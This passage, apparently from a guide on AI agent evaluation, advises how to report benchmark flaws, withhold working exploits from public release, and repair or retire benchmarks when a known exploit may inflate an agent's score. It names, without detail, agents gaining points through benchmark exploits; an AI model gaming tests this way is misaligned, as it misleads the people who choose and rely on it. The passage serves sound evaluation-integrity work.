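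A useful report lists the affected tasks, describes how the evaluator measured the effect, and gives the score without those tasks. It doesn't have to include a working exploit, which could end up in a model's training data. For the same reason, CAISI suggests sharing solution files only on request, and the builder can do the same with exploits.

Reporting a flaw isn't enough if it could change a decision that depends on the score. Suppose a company will buy whichever of two agents scores higher. The leader is ahead by 4 points, but a known exploit may account for 6 points of its score. The evaluator should repair the flaw before publishing a ranking, or not publish one. When faults affect a large part of a benchmark, retiring it may be better than adding another warning. OpenAI took that view when it withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.
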